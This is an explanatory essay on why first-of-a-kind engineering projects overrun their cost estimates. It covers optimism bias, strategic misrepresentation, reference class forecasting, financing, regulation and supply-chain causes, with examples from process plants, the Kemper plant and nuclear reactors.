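# Why first-of-a-kind engineering projects fail: cognitive, institutional and physical causes, and which a superintelligent designer could remove

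## What counts as an overrun, and two questions about its cause

A first-of-a-kind project has a design, process or scale that nobody has built and operated commercially before. Examples include the first plant to use a new chemical process, the first reactor of a new design, the first weapon of a new type, and familiar equipment built much larger than before. Such projects usually cost more, take longer and work less well than planned. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a RAND Corporation study for the US Department of Energy, examined 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in North America, most of them pioneers. The final cost almost always exceeded the estimates, and more than half of the plants missed their production goals in the second six months after start-up.

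Mississippi Power, a subsidiary of the utility Southern Company, designed the Kemper County power plant in Mississippi to turn lignite, a low-grade coal, into a fuel gas and burn the gas in turbines, producing 582 megawatts and capturing up to 65 percent of the carbon emissions. Global Energy Monitor's *Kemper Project* gives the estimate as $2.4 billion, with service to begin by May 2014. State regulators capped the cost at $2.88 billion, Power Magazine reported. When the forecast had reached $6.1 billion, a company spokesman told Industrial Info that the first estimates had "missed the amount of piping, labor, time and material" for the gasifier and the gas clean-up. More problems appeared during start-up, including leaking tubes in the equipment that cooled the gas. On 28 June 2017, with the forecast cost at $7.5 billion, the company suspended gasification and kept running the turbines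 on natural gas. By then the two gasifiers had run together, with both turbines making power from coal gas, for a total of 138 hours, according to the *IM Monthly Report* (2017) by URS, the engineering firm that monitored the project for the regulators.

### Overrun, baseline and shortfall

Cost overrun is actual cost minus estimated cost, in constant prices and against a stated baseline. The baseline is the estimate from which the measurement starts, for example the budget when the owners decided to build. Most researchers give the overrun as a percentage:

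overrun = (actual cost − baseline estimate) ÷ baseline estimate × 100

Constant prices keep general inflation out of the overrun. Analysts also typically leave financing costs out of both the estimate and the actual figure, according to *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018). A three-year delay can therefore cost an owner a great deal in interest on a plant that isn't earning anything, while barely changing the measured overrun.

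A performance shortfall is the amount by which a finished plant's output falls below its design capacity. It needs to be measured separately from cost because a plant can come in on budget and still never run properly. An owner who leaves out a purification unit, for example, lowers the plant's cost but may later lose output. Merrow and colleagues count only shortfalls that originate in the plant itself, excluding those caused by weak demand or a shortage of raw material.

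At Kemper the size of the overrun depends heavily on which figures one compares. The full $7.5 billion is about 213 percent above the estimate of $2.4 billion. But the full figure takes in a mine, a carbon dioxide pipeline and other items, and not all of it fell under the regulators' cap. The capped costs came to $5.95 billion, about 106 percent above the $2.88 billion that the regulators had allowed. (Neither percentage corrects for inflation.)

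### Where to start measuring

Estimates change as a project advances. In the sequence Merrow and colleagues describe, researchers first make a rough estimate, mainly to decide whether an idea deserves more money. The firm then defines the project by settling the scope, the layout and most of the major equipment, and makes a preliminary estimate. Approval at this point releases money for full engineering design, which can take a tenth or more of the capital cost, so it normally amounts to a decision to build. A budget estimate follows once engineering is at least 30 percent complete, and sometimes a "definitive" estimate when the design is nearly finished and suppliers have made firm bids.

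| Stage of the estimate | Average estimate as a share of actual cost | Overrun of a plant with exactly that ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 49% | 104% |
| Between research and the preliminary estimate | 62% | 61% |
| Preliminary estimate, in effect the decision to build | 78% | 28% |
| Budget estimate, engineering at least 30% complete | 83% | 20% |
| Definitive estimate, with firm bids | 93% | 8% |

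The first column comes from Merrow and colleagues, who had 106 estimates for 40 plants. They removed the effects of scope changes, misjudged inflation, new regulation, strikes and bad weather. The second column is calculated from the first, and it understates the average overrun because a few estimates that were far too low pull that average up.

A typical plant in this group, then, ran about 28 percent over when measured from the decision to build, and about 8 percent over when measured from the firm bids. Not every plant had an estimate at every stage, so part of the difference could arise because the rows cover different plants. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues, 2012) avoids this problem by measuring the same 37 transport projects over two successive periods. The projects' estimates rose by 19.7 percent on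 average between the formal decision to build and the start of construction. Between the start of construction and opening, the projects came in 4.5 percent below the newer estimate. A contract-price baseline begins at roughly the start of construction, so it would show these projects finishing slightly under budget.

Most of these projects were ordinary roads, railways, bridges and tunnels, so the percentages are weak evidence about first-of-a-kind projects. (The worst overrun in the wider Dutch sample, 164 percent, was on a project closer to first-of-a-kind, the first bored tunnel in the Netherlands.) But for first-of-a-kind projects too, the measured overrun depends heavily on the starting point, and officials often commit themselves informally well before the formal decision. Cantarelli and colleagues report that costs rose by 63.4 percent on average between the first estimate and the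 formal decision, and that in two case studies the overrun was four to five times larger when they measured from the informal commitment.

Researchers disagree about which budget to measure overruns against. Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar who built the best-known collection of overrun data, uses the budget at the formal decision to build. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, object that this baseline inflates overruns, and they recommend the budget at contracting. They also note that no international standard specifies how detailed an estimate must be at the decision to build.

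Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede the point about standards, and they agree that the contract is the right baseline for judging contractors. But they want to know whether the people who approved a project knew what it would cost, and those people could not have relied on a budget that did not yet exist. They also point out that Love, one of their critics, measured from the contract in an earlier study of 58 Australian transport projects and found 55 of them over budget. So overruns can still be common with a later baseline, though they do seem to be smaller. Studies of highway work in Indiana and Florida, which used the contract baseline, found average overruns of 5 and 9 percent, compared with 20 percent for roads in Flyvbjerg's worldwide data. But those highway jobs cost only about one to five million dollars each on average, so size may explain some of the difference.

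Flyvbjerg's argument is stronger for first-of-a-kind plants. Owners commit to these plants before much of the design is done, so a contract baseline would leave out much of what they did not know when they committed. Love's objection is still partly right, because different countries and firms make "the decision to build" at very different stages of design. A government that decides from a sketch will show bigger overruns than one that waits for full drawings, even if both build the same thing for the same money.

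### A low estimate and a high cost

Those two governments pay the same price and differ only in their estimates. Why the estimate was low and why the cost was high are separate questions, though discussions of overruns often treat them as one. According to Pedestrian Observations' *Do Costs Run Over or Are They Underestimated?* (2021), the literature on overruns is much richer than the literature on absolute costs.

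The RAND study shows that something can raise a plant's cost without making the estimate too low. Merrow and colleagues first suspected that the new environmental, health and safety rules of the 1970s had made many estimates badly inaccurate, and they report that they were "almost completely wrong". The rules did make plants more expensive, but estimators had mostly anticipated them and included the expense in their figures. Regulation therefore helps explain why the plants cost so much, but explains almost nothing about why the estimates were low. Conversely, if an estimator forgets to include a pump, the estimate is too low even though the plant costs no more than it would have anyway.

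Identifying the cause of an overrun is harder still because every cause has causes of its own. A proximate cause is the event that directly added cost. A root cause is an earlier condition that someone thinks explains that event. At Kemper the extra piping was a proximate cause. The spokesman's remark is consistent with several possible root causes, including wishful estimating, pressure to keep the figure low, and the fact that nobody had built such a gasifier at that scale and so nobody knew how much pipe it needed.

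Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that scope changes, geology and bad weather cause overruns, but that the root cause is human bias. In their view, bias leads planners to underestimate the scope of the work, and the overrun follows when the missing scope turns up during construction. They even describe the real problem as underestimation rather than overrun. This is a coherent explanation of the gap between estimate and outcome, and it may well be right. It doesn't answer the second question, because an unbiased planner at Kemper would have estimated a larger quantity of pipe, and the company would still have had to buy it.

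### An example with four numbers

Suppose a firm approves a new kind of plant at an estimated cost of 100. The best possible forecast from the information available at the time is 150. The plant actually costs 180. With everything they learnt, the builders could put up the same plant again for 120.

The overrun is 80, and the best forecast divides it in two:

180 − 100 = (150 − 100) + (180 − 150) = 50 + 30

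The 50 is avoidable forecast error, and the 30 is surprise that even an honest and competent estimator would have missed. Subtracting 120 from 180 gives the 60 that the firm spent because it did not yet know how to build the plant. That money went on rework, a vessel made of the wrong alloy, and a unit that had to be removed.

Ignorance can make a project more expensive without causing an overrun. The best forecast, 150, is 30 above the cost of the rebuilt plant, because a good forecaster knows that the builders of something new will make mistakes, even if he cannot tell where. If the firm had forecast the full 180, there would have been no overrun, but ignorance would still have added 60 to the cost.

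A perfect forecaster, meaning one who makes the best possible use of the information at hand, would raise the firm's estimate to 150 and so reduce the overrun by 50. The plant would still cost 180, so the better forecast saves money only if it changes the firm's decision to build. If the finished plant is worth 140 to the firm, an estimate of 100 leads it to build and lose 40, whereas an estimate of 150 leads it not to build. If the plant is worth 200, the firm builds in either case and pays the same amount. Knowing beforehand what the first build would teach, however, would reduce the cost of the plant from 180 to 120.

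In a real project, only the 100 and the 180 appear in the accounts. The 120 becomes known if somebody builds a second plant under similar prices and rules, but often nobody does. Nobody ever observes the 150, and hindsight tends to inflate it because problems look obvious once they have happened. Merrow and colleagues give sample remarks, including "Everybody knows that stuff turns into concrete." They nonetheless found that most of the variation in estimating error was associated with things a firm could know early: how much of the technology was new, how well the firm had defined the project, and how complex the plant was. This is decent evidence that hindsight doesn't fully explain the gap between 100 and 150, at least for process plants of that period.

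### Three families of explanation

Explanations for overruns fall into three groups. The first is that estimates are too low, through either optimism bias (an unintended tendency to expect lower costs and fewer problems than experience warrants) or strategic misrepresentation (deliberately understating cost or overstating benefit to get a project approved). The second is that overruns come from the setting in which firms build, which includes financing, regulation, contracts and supply chains. The third is that they come from physical facts about the new plant that nobody could know before building and testing it.

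What a superintelligent designer (a hypothetical AI that far surpasses the best human engineers at design, inference and planning) could achieve depends on which explanation is right, and for how much of the money. Where bias is the cause, it could give the owners the 150 in place of the 100. If they were willing to listen, the benefit would come from the bad projects they then turned down. Institutional costs can also be part of the 120, and a better design reduces those only to the extent that it changes what regulators, lenders and suppliers require. Where physical facts are the cause, the possible saving is the 60, and how much of it the designer could save depends on how many of those facts it could work out from existing knowledge and how many can be discovered only in a running plant.

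## The case for biased and misrepresented estimates

The best-known explanation of overruns is that the estimates were too low. Flyvbjerg and colleagues tell planners, "Your biggest risk is you." They accept that tunnels run into bad rock and that designs change during construction, but argue that planners know this from earlier projects and still set aside too little money for it. Some planners do so out of honest optimism, and others deliberately, because a project with a realistic price might not win approval.

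### The planning fallacy

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the name "planning fallacy" to people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. Researchers later widened the term to cover costs, risks and benefits, as Flyvbjerg (2021) explains in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*. Kahneman and Tversky attributed the error to the information planners use. Planners usually take what the two later called the inside view, in which they divide a job into parts, estimate how each part will go, and add up the results. They could instead take the outside view and look at how similar jobs turned out.

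The inside view tends to give low figures because a plan describes one way for a job to succeed and leaves out the many ways it can go wrong. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with an independent 95 percent chance of going as intended. The chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. An estimator who assumes every step will go as planned has therefore estimated the cost of an outcome that probably won't happen, even though he was right to be confident about each step.

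Most of the experimental evidence for optimism bias comes from simple laboratory tasks with students, and Flyvbjerg concedes that nobody knows how far it carries over to real projects. He does cite a survey that asked the finance chiefs of large American companies for a range they were 80 percent sure would contain the next year's stock market return. The actual return fell outside the range 67 percent of the time, instead of the expected 20 percent. The finance chiefs were overconfident, which isn't quite the same as being optimistic, but an overconfident estimator would also set aside too little for surprises.

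### Why a low estimate pays

In strategic misrepresentation, sponsors knowingly understate a project's cost. They compete for limited funds, and a low estimate makes their project look better than its rivals. By the time the real cost emerges, the builders have spent so much that few owners will abandon the work.

The direct evidence comes from interviews. The planning scholar Martin Wachs spoke to a planner who had repeatedly raised the passenger forecast and cut the cost forecast for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the finished project cost more and attracted fewer passengers than predicted, the politician blamed his staff's forecasts. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that later interviews gave similar results. One planner said that planners often know the budget is too low, but that high costs reduce the chance of national funding.

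Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, describe "salami tactics", in which a promoter omits items from the estimate, such as safety work and some of the geological risk, and adds them a slice at a time after approval. In the accounts alone, these additions look like a series of scope changes.

Outsiders often struggle to tell whether a low estimate was deliberate. The company behind the Channel Tunnel told investors that 10 percent was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, and construction then cost 80 percent more than budgeted. Flyvbjerg (2009) says in *Survival of the Un-fittest* that the promoters hugely inflated the project's benefit-cost ratio, "deliberately or not".

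### The 2002 study

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl studied 258 transport projects from 20 countries, worth $90 billion. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 percent of them, and the average overrun was 28 percent. Rail projects ran over by 45 percent on average, bridges and tunnels by 34 percent, and roads by 20 percent.

They then reasoned by elimination. Honest technical mistakes would have made about as many estimates too high as too low, but far more were too low, and the difference was much too large to be chance. If the estimators had lacked experience or good methods, the errors should have shrunk as both improved, but the overruns were no smaller at the end of the 70 years of data than at the beginning. They concluded that lying best explains the underestimates, although they added that they had not given final proof.

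The argument that honest estimates would have improved over time assumes that planners can learn from their mistakes. To do so, they must make many estimates and find out fairly soon how wrong each one was, but someone who plans large railways may see only a few finished in a career. Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo made a related objection in a 2003 exchange with Flyvbjerg, that one can't assume experts learn from their own and others' mistakes. *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026) gives an average overrun of 159 percent for the Olympic Games, with no consistent trend up or down. The organisers are usually new to the job, which could explain the lack of progress without anyone having lied. The builders of a first-of-a-kind plant have even less chance to learn.

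A comparison of incentives would be better evidence, because it would connect the errors to a motive. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest one. In the United States, a formula distributes most federal highway money among the states, whereas funding for large rail, bridge and tunnel projects more often depends on winning votes. Roads also have the smallest overruns, as one would expect if competition encourages low estimates. But roads are simpler to build than tunnels, which could produce the same pattern, and the researchers call their suggestion speculation.

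### Delusion and deception together

Flyvbjerg later gave honest optimism a larger role. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, treat optimism and deliberate misrepresentation as complementary explanations. Kahneman moved towards the same view after interviewing officials who worked on large infrastructure decisions around New York. According to Flyvbjerg's account of his discussions with Kahneman, the mixture depends on political and organisational pressure. Optimism causes most of the damage when little is at stake. It remains when a minister or chief executive must have the project, but deliberate misrepresentation then matters more.

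This explanation is more plausible than the 2002 conclusion but harder to refute, since almost any low estimate can be attributed to either optimism bias or strategic misrepresentation. For example, *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes two researchers who looked for optimism bias in a construction project's estimates and didn't find it. They attributed the error to strategic misrepresentation instead, without clear evidence for that either.

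Bias and misrepresentation need different remedies. An honest optimist should welcome a better forecast, but a sponsor who already knows the real cost doesn't need one, and will change the estimate only if someone else checks it or if he is penalized for being wrong.

### The newest figures

The collection has grown greatly since 2002. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares 11,011 projects of 23 types in 126 countries, measuring overruns in constant prices from the final investment decision. The table gives a selection.

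| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 136 | 18% | 15% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| Defence | 115 | 52% | 20% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
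| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

The information technology row shows what statisticians call a fat tail. Fewer than one in five of these projects ran more than 50 percent over, yet the average overrun was 73 percent, so a minority of disasters must account for much of it. To describe such tails, the authors fitted a Pareto distribution to the projects that went over budget:

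P(X > x) = (m ÷ x)^α, for x ≥ m

Here X is actual cost divided by estimated cost, m is the point where the tail begins, and α measures how fast the tail thins out. Solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines form one group because builders assemble them from repeated standard units. For this group α was 2.63, so doubling x cuts the probability to about a sixth. For the other 19 types α was 0.97, so doubling x cuts the probability only by about half. When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, so the average of past overruns would tend to keep rising as more projects entered the records and would be a poor guide to the next one.

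The result for the 19 types is less secure than it sounds. The α of 0.97 is not far from 1.05, which would give a finite average. Information technology projects make up just over half of the group, so the figure may not describe power plants well. The comparison between the groups also has a weakness, because nobody has a good measure of how modular a project is, as the paper acknowledges, and the four types it classes as modular are the four with the smallest overruns in its own ranking.

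Still, the range from 1 percent to 233 percent is hard to explain by bias alone. People who plan solar farms are presumably no less optimistic than people who plan reactors, and they also want their projects approved. I think bias distorts estimates more when less can be checked. A solar developer can look up the price of a panel, and a banker can check it, whereas a reactor designer has to guess at much more. The unfamiliarity of the project is then part of the explanation. In the 2026 paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues themselves place modularity "at the level of root causes", a position that their earlier work reserved for bias.

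### Root causes and the dispute with Love

In that earlier work, from 2018, Flyvbjerg argues that bias leads planners to underestimate scope, which leads to overruns. He treats geology and complexity as causes, but not root causes. He accepts that nobody can predict which geological problem a particular tunnel will meet. But records of earlier tunnels show how often such problems occur and what they cost, so a planner can allow for them without knowing where they are. This argument depends on the records, so it is strong for the hundredth tunnel but much weaker for the first plant to use a new chemical process.

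Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui reject the whole approach and called the 2002 conclusions "akin to being fake news". According to TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, they divide researchers into "evolutionists", who blame cost overruns on changes in scope and definition as a project develops, and "psycho-strategists", who blame them on deception and optimism.

Besides disputing the baseline, the critics object that "error or lie" is a false choice. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that they never said a project couldn't suffer from both delusion and deception. That is true of their work from 2009 onwards. But in 2002 they put "Error or Lie?" in a paper's title and wrote in its abstract that error could not explain the underestimates and lying explained them best, so the objection seems fair for that paper.

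Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also complain that the 258 projects don't represent transport projects in general. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree, and point out that they said so in their 2002 paper. They argue that the true overruns are probably worse, because well-run organisations keep better records and managers of failed projects tend to withhold theirs. This is reasonable, but the bias could also run the other way, since auditors and public inquiries often document the worst failures in detail. Outsiders can't easily check which way it runs, because many owners supply their figures only under confidentiality agreements. Adding more projects found in the same way wouldn't remove the bias. The problem matters because so much other work depends on these data. Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, calls them the largest source on how major projects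 perform.

A more serious objection is that the 2002 study inferred motives from outcomes, and low estimates can't show what the estimators believed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer with the interviews, in which planners described changing the numbers. The interviews establish that deception happens, but not how much of the average overrun it accounts for. Most of them also concern public transport projects, whereas many first-of-a-kind plants are private, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues said in 2002 that nobody knew whether private projects did better or worse.

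Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, add that a "compulsion to theorize" leads researchers to explain almost everything about projects by the planning fallacy. The causal chain does invite this criticism. Whenever a project overruns, someone must have underestimated something, so finding an underestimate behind a scope change is no evidence of bias. The claim means something only if the planners could have known better at the time. (Flyvbjerg's side published a second reply, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and Budzier (2019), in *On de-bunking "Fake News" in the post-truth era*, about statistical errors in their critics' work.)

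Love and colleagues attribute overruns mainly to complexity, uncertainty and the limits of human forecasting. They note that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic, and that on large projects they work in teams, which may cancel out individual optimism. Flyvbjerg and colleagues respond that honest errors would make some estimates too high and others too low. That response isn't decisive, because even honest errors will lead to frequent overruns if owners tend to approve the projects whose estimates happen to be too low.

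The two sides have since moved closer. Ika, Love and the project management scholar Jeffrey Pinto argued in 2022 that error and bias both contribute. Pinto also co-wrote the 2025 review of forecasting methods with Chantal Cantarelli, who had signed Flyvbjerg's 2018 reply to Love. Cantarelli and colleagues write that the science is "far from settled". The remaining dispute is mostly about how much of the underestimation planners could have avoided with the records they had. One way to find out is to make forecasts from those records and see whether they are more accurate than the planners' own.

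### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. Flyvbjerg developed it from Kahneman and Tversky's work, and the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005, as Flyvbjerg (2006) recounts in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. It has three steps:

1. Choose a class of finished projects similar to the planned one.
2. List how far each of them ran over its estimate.
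3. Raise the new estimate by enough to reach the level of safety that the owner wants.

Suppose a project is estimated to cost 100, and ten similar projects had cost overruns of −5, 5, 15, 25, 40, 55, 70, 95, 140 and 310 percent. Five of the ten had overruns of 40 percent or less, so a budget of 140 has about an even chance of being enough. Forecasters call this budget the P50. Eight had overruns of 95 percent or less, so an owner who wants an 80 percent chance needs a budget of 195, the P80.

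The average overrun is 75 percent, which would give a budget of 175. This figure suits a government or firm with many projects, because money left over on some can pay for overruns on others. But the average depends heavily on the worst project, which ran 310 percent over. Without it, the average would be 49 percent. When the distribution has a fat tail and the sample is small, including or excluding one extreme overrun can change the forecast considerably.

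The forecaster doesn't need to know why any of the ten projects went over budget, because the final figures include the cost of the problems that estimators missed in each one. Supporters therefore say that the method allows even for "unknown unknowns", problems that nobody has thought of. Critics answer that past data can measure familiar risks but not true uncertainty. The method covers unforeseen problems to the extent that the new project's surprises cost about as much as the old ones did.

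### How well the method has worked

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 studies and found the results positive on the whole, but mixed. In a sample of 420 public buildings in Turkey, reference class forecasts came closer to the final cost than conventional estimates. Their advantage was greatest before design began, and by the end of design other statistical methods did better. A forecast for the Hangzhou Bay Bridge based on overruns from 30 large Chinese bridges was also closer to the actual cost than the original estimate. However, researchers who studied 110 transport projects in Iceland saw no urgent reason to change, because the existing estimates were already fairly accurate. A long case study of a Danish public megaproject found no improvement.

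A better forecast doesn't always lead to better decisions, either. In a study of 57 hydroelectric projects financed by the World Bank, the method would have stopped some projects that lost money but also some that were worth building, and the portfolio would have done no better.

Edinburgh's tram system exceeded a P80 forecast, and Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui count this against the method. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that one project in five should exceed a P80 forecast, and that the planners had in any case gone back to conventional estimating. They are right that a single overrun proves little, but a single bridge that finished near its forecast is equally weak evidence for the method. A proper test would take many P80 forecasts made before construction and check whether about 80 percent of them held.

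Deliberate misrepresentation is a harder problem. A sponsor who wants a budget of 100 and knows that reviewers will add 40 percent can submit an estimate of 71. Sponsors may also resist an honest correction because of its size. Based on Flyvbjerg's data, rail estimates need an extra 40 percent for an even chance of staying within budget, and 68 percent to reduce the risk of an overrun to one in ten. Cantarelli and colleagues doubt that many funders would accept so much. They worry that a compromise of 20 or 30 percent could be too small to help but still leave slack for people to spend. They recommend having one team make the estimate and another correct it.

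### The reference class of a first-of-a-kind project

For a first-of-a-kind project, the forecaster must choose a class of projects that differ from the new one in important ways, and this choice can matter more than any later calculation. Britain's National Infrastructure Commission commissioned a set of nuclear reference classes, described on its *Nuclear Power Stations* page. The annex covers 202 projects to build new reactors. The median overrun was 47 percent for pressurised water reactors, the most common type, and 119 percent for boiling water reactors. If a new design belonged to neither type and was estimated at 100, its P50 budget would be 147 using the first class and 219 using the second, and the forecaster couldn't determine from the records which class to use.

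Fusion is harder still, because there are no finished fusion power plants. According to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), the British fusion programme STEP uses a mixed class that includes fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and major transport projects. The mixture matters because average overruns differ widely between types of project. Based on the averages in the 2026 data, a plant estimated at $10 billion would cost about $14 billion if it overran like a rail project, $16 billion like an aerospace project, and $22 billion like a nuclear power station.

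Flyvbjerg thinks planners exaggerate this difficulty. He calls the tendency to see one's own project as more singular than it is "uniqueness bias", and says truly unique projects are rare. His best example is the Apollo programme. NASA's engineers first estimated its cost at $10 billion, assuming that everything would work. Under pressure from the agency's leaders they raised the figure to $13 billion, and the leaders then asked Congress for $20 billion. Flyvbjerg says this margin was the main reason Apollo, by his account, was delivered on budget. Apollo shows that the leaders of a very novel project can recognise that the inside view is too low and correct it. But they relied on judgment to do so, and one success doesn't show that other leaders would judge as well.

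Even a rough reference class is likely to improve on an estimate that assumes everything will go to plan. A forecaster who picks the wrong nuclear class will still be closer to the usual outcome than one who adds 10 percent to such an estimate. But industry may not be the best basis for choosing a class. Cantarelli and colleagues suggest that researchers consider grouping projects by complexity as well as by type. The 1981 RAND study had linked estimating errors to complexity and to the amount of new technology. For a first-of-a-kind plant, the most useful comparison may be with plants that were equally new when their owners approved them, even if they made something different.

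## The case for financing, regulation and supply chains

Choosing the right class of earlier projects improves an owner's forecast but doesn't make the plant cheaper. The second family of explanations is about the cost itself. Its supporters point out that one country can take twice as long as another to build the same reactor, even though the physics is the same. They attribute the difference to lenders, regulators, contracts, suppliers and the skill of the crews. Most of the evidence comes from nuclear power, because companies have built the same designs repeatedly under different rules.

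### Interest during construction

An owner starts borrowing when work starts but earns nothing until the plant runs, so interest builds up in the meantime. Consider a plant with an overnight cost of 100, meaning what it would cost if builders could put it up in a single night and nobody had to pay interest. If the owner spends equal amounts in the middle of each year for T years, at an interest rate r, the bill on completion is

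total = (100 ÷ T) × (1 + r)^½ × ((1 + r)^T − 1) ÷ r

The table compares a six-year schedule with two kinds of four-year delay.

| Interest rate | Finished in six years | Slow work throughout, ten years | Built in six years, then idle for four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 109 | 116 | 123 |
| 8% | 127 | 151 | 173 |

At 8 percent interest, slow work adds 24 to the cost and a standstill at the end adds 46. The standstill costs more because the owner has borrowed all the money by then. First-of-a-kind plants are especially prone to late standstills because many of their faults appear only at start-up, as at Kemper.

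Overrun figures usually leave out interest, which can be a large part of a project's cost. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) report that interest made up about 65 percent of the total cost of American reactors begun in the mid-1970s, up from about 35 percent for those begun a decade earlier.

A delay also raises the costs that analysts do count, because the owner keeps paying for staff, cranes and site offices. The French utility EDF is building two reactors at Hinkley Point C in south-west England, and its *2025 annual results* (2026) put the cost of a further 12-month delay at £1 billion, or about 3 percent of the project's cost. Third Way's *Parting the Red Tape Sea* cites 4.64 percent a year for transport projects. At those rates, a four-year delay would add roughly 11 to 19 percent to a project's cost.

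Still, interest only multiplies the cost of a delay that something else has caused. Lenders charge more for risk, so the interest rate itself partly depends on past overruns. In a foreword to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Unlocking Reductions in the Construction Costs of Nuclear* (2020), the agency's director-general wrote that recent overruns were making future projects look riskier.

### Rules that change during construction

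For the process plants in the RAND study, estimators had mostly allowed for new regulation, and Merrow and colleagues attributed only about a quarter of the underestimation to all external factors combined. Regulation caused more trouble for American reactors in the 1970s because the rules kept changing after work had begun. If a regulator asks for a thicker wall before the engineers have drawn it, the owner pays for more concrete, but if the crew has already poured the wall, the owner also pays for demolition, new drawings, a new approval and the time of everyone waiting to work in that room.

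Eash-Gates and colleagues summarise a 1988 account of this from a US Department of Energy cost database. It lists rapid growth in codes and standards, designs that kept changing in response, rework, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale among workers, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* describes how costs and building times then rose sharply for plants under construction. But the builders of St. Lucie 2 in Florida finished in six years for about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, a competitive price. New rules therefore made high costs and delays more likely, but not inevitable.

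Regulatory differences between countries also affect costs. Heikkilä (2025), in *Effects of Regulatory Differences on Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs and Schedules*, modelled two Korean reactors, the APR1400 and the smaller APR1000, which its designers had adapted to European requirements. In the model, the APR1000 was clearly more expensive per unit of power. Much of the difference came from a second containment building and a core catcher, a structure that would hold the fuel if it melted through the reactor vessel.

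Heikkilä adds that such changes can be extensive enough to produce a new type of plant. This is one of the better arguments for the institutional view, since different rules can turn a design with a long record in one country into a first-of-a-kind project in the next.

### Starting before the design is finished

The Sydney Opera House is the classic example of starting construction too early. *Appendix A How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* recounts that the client signed contracts before anyone had turned Jørn Utzon's winning proposal into drawings that builders could use. When Utzon left in 1966, seven years into construction, the interior still had no complete drawing. The first estimate was 7.2 million Australian dollars and the final cost was 103 million, not adjusted for inflation.

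Changes cost more the later they come. The software engineer Barry Boehm estimated that a change costs five times as much during design as when the customer is still setting the requirements, ten times as much during coding, and 50 times as much during testing. Those multiples are for software and probably don't apply to power plants, but late changes surely cost more there too.

Owners still have reasons to start early. Politicians may want to see work begin, and a government often has to commit before its officials can pay for detailed design. But saving interest is a poor reason to start early. At 8 percent, an owner who has spent 5 on drawings pays 0.4 to wait another year, compared with about 10 if the finished plant in the table stands idle for a year. Even allowing for the income that an earlier start might bring, an extra year of design is cheap if it prevents a year of standstill.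 However, a new kind of plant also has problems that engineers can't solve on paper, and extra design time doesn't help with those.

### Divided responsibility

An owner typically hires one firm to design the plant, another to manage construction, and many more to supply parts and labour. Each firm is responsible for its own work, but problems often start where one firm's work meets another's. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite interviews with workers on American nuclear sites, who were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours. The main reasons were missing tools and materials, overcrowded work areas, and scheduling conflicts between trades.

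In South Korea, by contrast, a single utility, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, designs, builds, owns and operates the country's reactors, and the Breakthrough Institute found that their costs fell continuously. But Korea also began by importing large foreign reactors, and so skipped the early demonstration phase. We can't tell from the Korean record whether having a single utility or skipping that phase mattered more.

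Contracts also determine who pays for an overrun. For Sizewell C, a planned copy of Hinkley Point C, the British government expects a construction cost of £40.5 billion to £47.7 billion. According to *Sizewell C* (2026), a report by parliament's Public Accounts Committee, consumers could pay £9.8 billion more during construction and another £12 billion over the plant's 60-year life if the cost reached the top of that range. Private investors would have to put in only £30 million more. The committee doubts that these terms give investors a strong enough incentive to keep costs down.

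Making the contractor pay for overruns doesn't always protect the owners. At Vogtle, a two-reactor project in the state of Georgia, Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, had accepted much of the risk of an overrun. It filed for bankruptcy in 2017, and the owners had to take over the project and its remaining costs.

### Suppliers and crews out of practice

Western countries built few reactors between about 1990 and 2005. Factories stopped making reactor parts, and experienced welders retired. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, recent projects have helped rebuild supply chains, so the first owners to build after the gap paid to train the industry as well as build their plants.

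The best evidence for lost skill is how slowly crews worked. Eash-Gates and colleagues measured how much steel and concrete workers installed per hour. At Vogtle and at V.C. Summer, an abandoned project in South Carolina, crews installed steel three to four times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly, even though both projects used prefabricated modules that the designers had expected to save time. The researchers name gaps in training and the extra steps needed to check the modules' quality as possible causes.

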